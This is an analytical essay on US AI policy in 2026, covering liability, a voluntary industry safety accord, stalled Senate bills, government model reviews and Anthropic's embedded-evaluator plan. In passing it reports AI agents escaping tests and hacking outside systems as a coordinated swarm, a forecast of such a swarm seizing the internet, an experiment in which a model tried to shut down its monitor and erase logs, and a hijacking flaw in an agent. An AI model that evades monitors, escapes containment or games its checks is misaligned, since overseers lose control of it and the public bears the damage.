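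So in the example, others would bear at least $9 trillion of the loss regardless of the law. Most of it would fall on the victims, and the government would face enormous pressure to help them. Bessent can refuse to give the labs a liability shield, but their limited assets would still cap what they could pay. Reducing that risk requires rules, inspections or a slower pace before an accident happens.

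His own department already works this way with banks. Banks must keep enough capital to absorb losses and must admit government examiners, a practice Amodei cites as a precedent for placing outside assessors in the labs. After Anthropic released Mythos in April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the banks to the Treasury. FedScoop describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury runs with the government's cybersecurity agency to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Bessent evidently doesn't think the threat of a lawsuit is enough to keep a bank's computers safe, and he told the committee that he was trying to apply what the financial sector had learned to other sectors.

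### The AI economy and the hostility to AI

In October Bessent addressed a different fear, that the AI boom is a bubble, with share prices far above what the companies will ever earn. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* that on 21 October he dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks to the economy from the boom. At the time, worries about AI spending were driving down technology shares worldwide, and the fall continued the next day.

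A systemic risk is one that could spread through the financial system and stop it working, so Bessent was not promising that prices would hold. In a March podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he had explained that "Markets go up and down" and that what matters is that they are "continuous and functioning". In his experience, people panic when markets close and they can't tell what anything is worth. By that standard, a steep fall in AI shares would not alarm him much as long as people could still buy and sell.

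But it would weaken his argument about liability. If the lab in the example fell in value from $1 trillion to $500 billion, the extra safety work would be worth $5 billion to it instead of $10 billion, although the danger to the public would be the same. A lab short of money would also be under more pressure to release its next model early.

A Treasury Secretary has good reasons to want the boom to continue. The Treasury collects taxes and borrows when they fall short of spending. In an interview about 2025 that The Singju Post transcribed, Bessent put the annual deficit at about $1.78 trillion. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, and the federal government collects about 17% of that in revenue. An extra 1% of output would bring in about $50 billion a year, less than 3% of the deficit. Only very fast growth would reduce the deficit much, and AI is one of the few things that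 might produce it.

In *Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, Bessent told the House committee that his department had "tirelessly pursued pro-growth policies". The Daily Signal quotes him in May as saying of AI, "What we don’t want to do is stifle innovation." Leaving safety to liability suits someone with these aims, because it needs no new agency or budget money and doesn't delay any models. That it suits his aims is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make it wrong.

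Some of Bessent's interests favor caution over speed. He also chairs the council of regulators that watches for threats to the financial system, and he would have to respond to a serious attack on the banks within hours. E&E News reported that he was privately alarmed at how slowly AI policy was moving, even before the White House again delayed an executive order on AI. He had taken an outsize role in shaping that order, and the drafting caused tension between him and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

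By November he was also blaming the companies for public opinion of AI. WORLD's *Bessent blames tech company messaging for AI backlash* (2026) appeared on 12 November, about a week after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. He may be partly right, since the September warnings came from people inside the industry and reached a very large audience. But the public had also heard about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, and better messaging wouldn't have changed that.

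The complaint is also in tension with Bessent's September argument that the labs should answer for the risk because they know the most about it. The public learns much of what the labs know when their staff speak up. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence was bad publicity for AI, but a court, an insurer or a Treasury Secretary would want to know it. A company that expects blame for frightening people has less reason to let its staff publish such information.

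## The administration's policy of growth and self-policing

Bessent's refusal of a liability shield was part of a wider policy he called "safe acceleration". Trump calls the safety part "self-policing". The policy was more than a year old when Amodei published his essay, so Bessent was defending a course the administration had already chosen.

### From the AI Action Plan to the "hoax"

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required labs to tell the government about safety tests on their largest models. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which proposed more than ninety actions for federal agencies. Most were meant to promote growth, for example through quicker permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI.

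The plan also addressed safety. Its priorities included model evaluations, national security assessments, biosecurity and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. But the plan applied mainly to the government, giving agencies research to fund and tests to develop without imposing new duties on the labs.

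State legislatures were the main obstacle to this policy. Three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. The plan instead advised agencies to direct AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

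A president can't repeal a state law alone, so in March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with its framework for a national AI law. The framework would override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. It was still a proposal in July.

California, New York and Illinois have nevertheless all enacted laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California applies its law to matter for AI governance across the country and abroad. Under these laws, a lab in San Francisco already has legal duties, so "self-policing" describes only its position under federal policy. The term would become more accurate if Congress passed the White House framework.

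In September 2026, Trump called the warnings of doom a "hoax", attacked Amodei by name and ruled out new federal rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", a villain to Trump's political movement.

Calling a warning a hoax is a stronger charge than calling it wrong, because it implies that someone behind the warning knows it is false. That charge doesn't fit Coxon or Hubinger well, since Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and Hubinger's post embarrassed his own employer.

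Anthropic's leaked share prospectus is more ambiguous. Basu reports that in it the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is poor evidence of whether the company's leaders believe it or are using it as advertising, because lawyers put every conceivable risk into a prospectus to prevent investors from suing over omissions.

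On 29 September Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hubinger had used "superintelligence" in the researchers' much narrower sense, whereas the government's term covers even a program that drafts emails. In *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) clarified that the term in the Accord's title meant AI in general. The confusion could become serious in legislation. For example, Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would ban AI in general if the term were read in the government's sense.

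### What the companies signed

Trump signed the order on the same Tuesday as the Accord, which followed a White House meeting with the heads of the AI companies. He published the Accord on his social network, Truth Social. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. It is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so accounts that use that title can seem to describe a different document.

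Amodei signed for Anthropic himself. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day, which probably explains why Brockman signed instead. The White House seems to have prepared the document in a hurry. The image it posted gives Trump's title as "President of the Unites States", as Martinez (2026) points out in *Donald Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*.

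The six do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to frontier models through their cloud services, or Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Unlike a pledge, which covers only the companies that make it, a law would cover every company that met its definition of a frontier developer, including ones that don't exist yet.

The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, a separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the faults they reveal. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes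 its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

Large banks organise their risk control in much the same way, with separate internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee. But government examiners can also demand a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice. The Accord has no equivalent to these examiners, and the reports in its four layers go no higher than the board.

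A *New York Times* investigation published on the day of the signing found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, according to company emails, executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

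People at OpenAI saw the problem but lacked the power to make the company act. A second internal team might have met the same response. The Accord's board committee is more promising because it would hear from internal and outside auditors as well as from management, but it would still need directors willing to delay a product.

The Accord contains no deadlines or penalties, and no agency enforces it. The four layers do not require a lab to hold back a model until known faults are fixed. A company could sign in September, appoint its outside auditor the following summer, receive a damning report and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

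Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding". A morally binding promise depends on the conscience or reputation of the person who made it, not on a court, so the phrase was an admission that the government could not compel anyone to comply. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026) quotes him as also calling the document "almost like a constitution in a way" because "the biggest people in the world" had signed it. The comparison is odd, since courts enforce a constitution even against presidents. He seems to have meant that the text was short and general, and that important people would be ashamed to go back on it.

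His reason for leaving the job to the companies was that the models are so complex. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said. This is a respectable argument for self-policing, and it resembles Bessent's point that a lab knows its own model best. But the Accord he had just signed calls for outside evaluators to examine the models.

Trump added that if people misused the models, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies might well catch a criminal who used a model to rob a bank, but the Hugging Face incident involved no such criminal. The main federal hacking law applies to people who gain access intentionally, and prosecutors would struggle to find such a person in that case.

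### Whether a pledge is enough

The best case for the Accord is that the companies could start on it the next morning, while Congress would have needed months at least. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them without waiting. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Amodei called the Accord "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

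A trial period could also produce a better law. Few people have audited a frontier model, and a year of attempts would show which checks find real faults. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the proposals in a December 2024 report by a House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. If Congress had written those proposals into law, the law would have become outdated just as fast.

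Congress usually handles this by passing a general duty and letting an agency write and update the details. The White House framework rules out a new agency, but an existing one could do the work. The speed of AI progress is also a reason to worry about a pledge with no deadline. If that progress can make a report obsolete in under two years, the companies may still be learning how to audit their models after those models have been replaced.

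It is doubtful that the administration wants a law to follow. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering whether to give the agreement legal force. But Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson offered "steady hands" but no bill. Amodei and Zuckerberg had signed the agreement as a starting point. Sacks, however, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu took to mean that Sacks regarded the mission as accomplished.

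Critics replied that the Accord binds nobody. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a *Newsweek* commentary whose writer thought morality was perhaps the last word anyone would associate with American boardrooms. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. A pledge does not change the incentive this gives developers to take risks.

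The labs have made such promises before. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, among them outside testing of models before release. Others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model.

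These scores could be too harsh, because companies may do more than they disclose, particularly on security. Even so, they suggest that signing a commitment at the White House does not predict much about what a particular company will do. The companies also differed a lot, and the least careful one matters most when they are racing each other.

"Binds nobody" is a slight exaggeration. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving consumers, so a lab that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it would be taking a risk, although Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing. Investors could sue over a false statement in a prospectus. Someone harmed by a model could also sue, and cite the four layers as evidence of what a careful lab does. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a similar lawsuit, a class action over Hugging Face. All of this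 depends on somebody suing after the event.

On the day of the signing, Altman also gave an example of self-policing when he said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might help, because a company without public shareholders can postpone a model with less fear for its share price. But at the time OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, from private investors who will also expect a return.

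### The blocked Senate bill and the midterms

Some senators wanted more than a pledge. In mid-September, a group of them was negotiating a draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. This made it a possible bargain in which the industry would avoid having to follow different rules in each state and the federal government would gain a power it doesn't have.

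The talks had stalled by the morning of the Accord. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiators might not even introduce a bill before the November election.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried a quicker route that week with a bill for mandatory safety reviews of AI models. He asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids weeks of debate but fails if a single member objects, and one Republican objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) notes that the Senate passed two of his other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax authority.

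One objection is enough to block unanimous consent, so it is little evidence of how the Senate would have voted. The procedure works for uncontroversial bills, and a bill giving the government a say over the country's most valuable companies was unlikely to pass that way. The attempt showed that Warner had a text ready, and its failure left the Accord without a statute behind it for the moment.

From January 2027, the Democrats' victory in November will let them decide which bills reach the floor of each house. Johnson's reluctance will then matter much less, and Warner will not have to rely on unanimous consent. He will have to reintroduce the bill, because bills that have not passed expire when the old Congress ends.

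Passing it will remain difficult. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the Democrats would need Republican support. Trump can also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Democrats could attach safety reviews to a bill he wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill, but they would have to bargain to get them included.

Their new committee chairs will not need Trump's agreement to summon lab executives or demand documents, including the reports that outside auditors write under the Accord. A lab that had promised an audit and never commissioned one would have to admit it under oath. The committees would still have far less power than a regulator, but they could check whether labs had kept the pledge.

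### How the government reviews models, and what it can stop

The federal government already tests some frontier models, with the labs' permission. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security threats such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

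In such a review, the lab gives government staff access to its model. The staff measure the model's dangerous abilities, try to defeat its safeguards, and report their findings to the lab, which decides how to respond.

This can work well. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have taken control of the machine the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI's staff combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

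The example is also evidence against Trump's remark about how hard it is for outsiders to get into these models, because a few government specialists found something that the company's own engineers had misjudged. But it was an easy case for a voluntary system, since the repair was quick and OpenAI had every reason to make it. If the only remedy had been to withdraw the product for six months, CAISI could not have forced OpenAI to do it.

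Bessent reserved the administration's right to step in, but that right has little clear basis in federal statute. No federal law gives an agency a general power to stop an American company from releasing an AI model to Americans, and the laws that officials might try to use were all written for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Congress periodically renews, lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and collect information from industry. Biden used it for the reporting rule that Trump revoked. The act is much better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Export controls could keep a model's weights from going abroad, but the lab could still sell the model at home. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, and an unsafe model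 built by an American lab doesn't obviously qualify.

The administration can also put informal pressure on companies, because it is a large customer, grants export licences, and can frighten investors by criticising a company in public. But this pressure depends on who is in office and whom they dislike, and a company can fight it in court, as Anthropic did after its dispute with the Pentagon.

The Senate draft would have provided the missing power. By ruling out new federal regulations, the administration is also giving up the clearest legal basis for the intervention Bessent described.

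### Where Bessent and Trump part

Bessent and Trump agree on most of the policy. Neither wants new federal rules or would accept a slowdown that made the United States lose its lead. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On the morning of the Accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, a word Bessent had used in May.

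Trump calls the danger a hoax, while Bessent wants to be "prepared for every occasion." These can't both be the administration's considered view, because there is no reason to prepare for a hoax. The Accord that Trump signed is closer to Bessent's view. Its first layer covers biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems by themselves, which were among the dangers raised in the September warnings. Perhaps Trump uses "hoax" only for human extinction and takes the smaller dangers seriously. He may also have signed mainly to calm the public.

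Trump and Bessent also trust the companies for different reasons. Trump relies on their public promises. Bessent wants them to fear having to pay for the damage they cause, which is a less flattering view of them and probably a safer one. If moral commitments were enough, a liability shield from Congress would hardly matter.

Trump spoke of the government catching people after they had misused a model, while Bessent spoke of it stepping in when a lab ignored safety concerns, which could happen before any harm was done. Bessent also wanted more attention to "resilience and defense", which is the most practical part of his position and the part that depends least on self-policing. A bank that has repaired its software is safer whether the attacker is a foreign state, a teenager or an escaped AI agent, and it does not have to trust the labs' promises.

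These differences would matter most in a crisis, but as Treasury Secretary, Bessent can't stop a model release on his own authority. With no statute to rely on, he would have to persuade Trump to use one of the ill-fitting laws or to pressure the company while its rivals moved ahead. That would be hard if Trump really believed the danger was a hoax.

Other replies to Amodei at the time were closer to Trump's position than to Bessent's. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the White House event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Huang, sitting beside Trump, disputed the premise of pacing, saying there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and that the developers were "moving together as one". He is right that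 some safety work needs better technology, but Amodei's complaint was about time, and a lab can't sell a finished model during the same month it spends testing it. On 4 October, the day after Axios released the Bessent interview, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent as members.

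## Whether Amodei's warning came without solutions

Trump put Bessent in that group two days after Bessent complained to Allen about alarmism without solutions. By then Amodei had published two sets of proposals, one in June and one in September.

### What Amodei proposed in June

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, starts from the problem that AI moves faster than Congress. A law can take several years to pass, and Amodei thinks that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". Before that paper, Anthropic had mostly backed transparency laws, which make labs publish their safety procedures and test results but don't let anyone block a model. Amodei writes that this was deliberate, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a more detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks.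 His main evidence that it was time for stronger rules was Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed the banks in April.

Amodei wanted a system for AI similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which an aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner until the agency has certified the design. A qualified outsider would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Labs would also have to guard their model weights against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

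The testers could be civil servants or private firms that the government licensed and inspected. Amodei wanted Congress to limit the blocking power to the four dangers and guard against political favouritism. Anthropic had reason to worry about favouritism because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain threat months earlier.

Anthropic published a legislative framework at the same time. Its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for regular public reports on each lab's overall risk and for every frontier developer to engage at least one independent evaluator. Federal law would override state law only on the safety functions it covered, so states could still regulate matters such as child safety.

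These proposals would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed a month later, because a power to block releases doesn't stop agents from getting out while their makers are still testing them. Amodei had also written in June that models might soon need to be treated more strictly, more like nuclear materials than aircraft, but he thought lawmakers shouldn't act prematurely. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

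### Why he asked for more time

Amodei changed his position quickly. In January he still thought that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because authoritarian states would carry on regardless, as Puel recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), a French edition of the September essay.

Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident convinced him. He was struck by how the agents in the incident behaved as a group. He describes a swarm that acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", in which agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed.

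His forecast that a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months combines the two. If AI systems improve quickly and the labs don't fix the misalignment as quickly, a later swarm will be just as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, and far more capable. It would hold the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under its control, and the possible damage would keep growing after that.

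Counted from September 2026, Amodei's period ends between March and September 2027. He had written in June that Congress can take several years to act, so by his own estimates a plan that needed new laws would probably come too late. This may be why he began with something Anthropic could do without anyone's permission.

Under the pacing Amodei describes, labs would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He writes that "progress will still seem fast."

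Amodei had rejected the 2023 proposals for a pause because he saw no good use for the time. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) lists the four uses he now had in mind. The first is "operational excellence", which covers better monitoring, better-sealed test environments and cleaner training data. The second is alignment research. The third is interpretability, which might let researchers look inside a model much as a brain scan lets doctors look inside a head. The fourth is testing, which would need to be more varied because more capable models get better at seeming aligned while hiding real problems.

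The operational work is the most likely to produce results. Keeping agents inside a test environment is an engineering problem, and a lab that spent three extra months on it would probably make progress. Alignment and interpretability are research problems, so an extra year might produce a breakthrough or only more papers.

An experiment that Ball describes helps to explain why Amodei expects to learn from current models. In work that Anthropic published on 1 September, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew were open to cheating. They then gave it a very hard mathematical proof, with a monitor checking for one particular cheat. When the model couldn't find an honest solution, it tried to shut down the monitor and wipe the log. It tried to get round the safety checks in 38% of sessions under one set of instructions and in 86% under a more aggressive set. Before this training,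 the model did so in 0% and 2% of sessions, respectively.

The researchers had deliberately made a model misbehave and measured the change, which was hardly possible with the models of 2023, but they had not found a fix. Ball complains that too little of this knowledge reaches the people who use the products. Two weeks after Anthropic published the experiment, the security page for its coding tool still warned users about outside attackers, but not about a model that might work around its own safeguards.

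### The three steps

Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab. Under Amodei's plan, they would check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Their access to training fills a gap in the June proposals, because the evaluators might notice a badly run test long before release.

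Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators immediately and called on governments to make the other frontier companies do the same. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic's safety reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

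Six days after the essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay Accenture even though it said pooled or government money would be better.

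Amodei was vaguer about what should follow a bad report. He wanted the evaluators to verify, report and help assess, none of which includes the power to stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, raises a similar worry. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (secretly working against their developers), welcomed the idea of embedded evaluators. But it warned that their work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. It suggested that labs make definite safety claims, which the evaluators would then try to confirm or refute. A lab might claim, for example, that its agents can't reach the internet during tests.

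Embedded evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves. Amodei called them the key to verifying any pacing commitments, but as of September Anthropic had not committed to a particular pace.

The plan was for frontier companies in democratic countries to slow down together by agreeing on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Anthropic couldn't commit to this alone, and governments would have to help with the antitrust problem. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that antitrust law might prevent one.

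The waiver Amodei asked for covered only safety conversations, so it might not have been enough to let the labs slow down together. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter labs even from testing models together or sharing safety information, and a narrow waiver would help with those. But an agreement to delay products is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, so the labs could lawfully discuss slowing down and still be unable to do it.

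Amodei also didn't give a number for the limit until November. Anyone drafting an agreement would have to decide whether to measure progress by computing power, test scores or the months between models, and then find someone to enforce it. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly reflecting humanity's diversity set the pace instead of the labs or national governments. Such an assembly might have more legitimacy than a handful of chief executives, but it would take time to convene, and Amodei thought there might be only six to twelve months.

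Global coordination is a job for governments. The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. According to Nolan, Amodei suggested starting with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That ban would be worth having, but it would not change the pace of AI development. Anthropic made no commitment on global coordination, and it is hard to see what a company could have offered. Amodei admitted that some of the steps might be much harder than others, and wrote that nobody needed to take them strictly in order.

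### What counts as a solution

If any proposal counts as a solution, Bessent's charge is false when applied to Amodei, who had made detailed proposals in June and more in September. The administration had also just endorsed a weaker form of one of Amodei's ideas. The Accord, which Trump signed earlier in the week of the interview, includes outside audits that resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators.

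The answer is more mixed if a solution has to be specific enough to enact. The June proposals mostly meet that standard, because they specify which models a law would cover, what testers would look for and what the government could do if they found it. In mid-September senators were negotiating a draft that included a similar power to block unsafe models, so they evidently found the idea specific enough to work with.

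Embedded evaluators were specific enough for a company to adopt, and Anthropic named its first one within a week. A regulator, however, would have needed standards that Anthropic admitted didn't exist. Amodei had named his essay after slowing the frontier, but its proposed limit on the rate of progress was not ready to enact because it didn't include a number that legislators could put in a bill.

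Nobody had a technical fix for loss of control. Hubinger had said that Anthropic didn't have one, and Amodei was asking for time because the research was unfinished. If "solutions" means a technical fix, Bessent would be right about Amodei, but he would be equally right about every other lab and his own department. Making companies pay for harm gives them a reason to look for a fix, but it doesn't supply one. Requiring a fix before a warning would also be dangerous, since an engineer who finds a crack in a dam should report it before working out how to repair it.

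In his next answer to Allen, Bessent told the executives to slow down, which points to a better complaint. Nothing Anthropic had done under the plan by then had slowed the company down. Puel describes Amodei's unilateral commitments as modest, though the first of their kind from a lab. A critic could fairly have said that Amodei had offered several solutions, but that Anthropic had started with the one least likely to delay its next model.

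### The charge of self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him in charge. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, argues that every part of this plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any part that hinders it. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". At the time, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market.

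A coordinated slowdown benefits the leading company by preserving its lead. Amodei comes close to conceding this when he writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that might join, but a company in third place could reasonably wonder whether he meant the leader's advantage. Still, a rule that slowed everyone would also slow Anthropic, which has a lot to lose from a late product because it is about to sell shares.

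Karpf is most persuasive about the evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic would be admitting its evaluators voluntarily. Karpf also asks who would pay them, and how much. He keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator working alongside Anthropic's staff has the same skills but earns $80,000, that person will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, their pay will come from people with a large stake in the company they are judging. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

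Amodei had already accepted part of this criticism. He wanted governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and his June proposals would have had the government inspect any private testers. Anthropic had said it wasn't the ideal source of the money. The obvious remedy for these conflicts of interest is a law backed by public funding, which the administration had ruled out, so Karpf's argument is of little use to Bessent. Karpf and Bessent do agree about liability. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency could do more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

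Sacks suspected a deliberate attempt to burden rivals. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes his claim that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for state regulation that was damaging startups. The theory is plausible in general, since a safety test may cost a small company as much as a large one.

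But Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter regulation of smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. The June proposals fit that position, because only models above the computing threshold would need testing, and most startups never train anything so large. Sacks's charge is stronger for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because it would have to pay the full cost of testing just as it became a serious competitor. But by then it would also be spending enormous sums on computing, so testing would probably be a small part of its costs.

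Sacks's charge doesn't help Bessent, because a company promoting a particular set of rules has a proposal, even if it's a selfish one. Karpf also assumes that Amodei has a plan, and objects to letting him shape the rules for his own industry. These are good reasons for Congress to draft the rules itself, but they don't support the complaint that Amodei had nothing to offer.

### What followed the interview

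When Bessent spoke to Allen, he could not have known how Anthropic would carry out its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

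Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the cuts were justified. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

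A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. METR published two reports on 5 November that support both sides of that argument. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had access to private data and publicly questioned one of the company's safety judgements, which is a large part of an outside evaluator's job.

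METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns one of the two developments that had changed Amodei's mind, the growing role of AI in AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, the company had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had announced in October, which was limited to certain categories. Readers can see METR's main conclusions about risk but can't check much of the evidence. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw that evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

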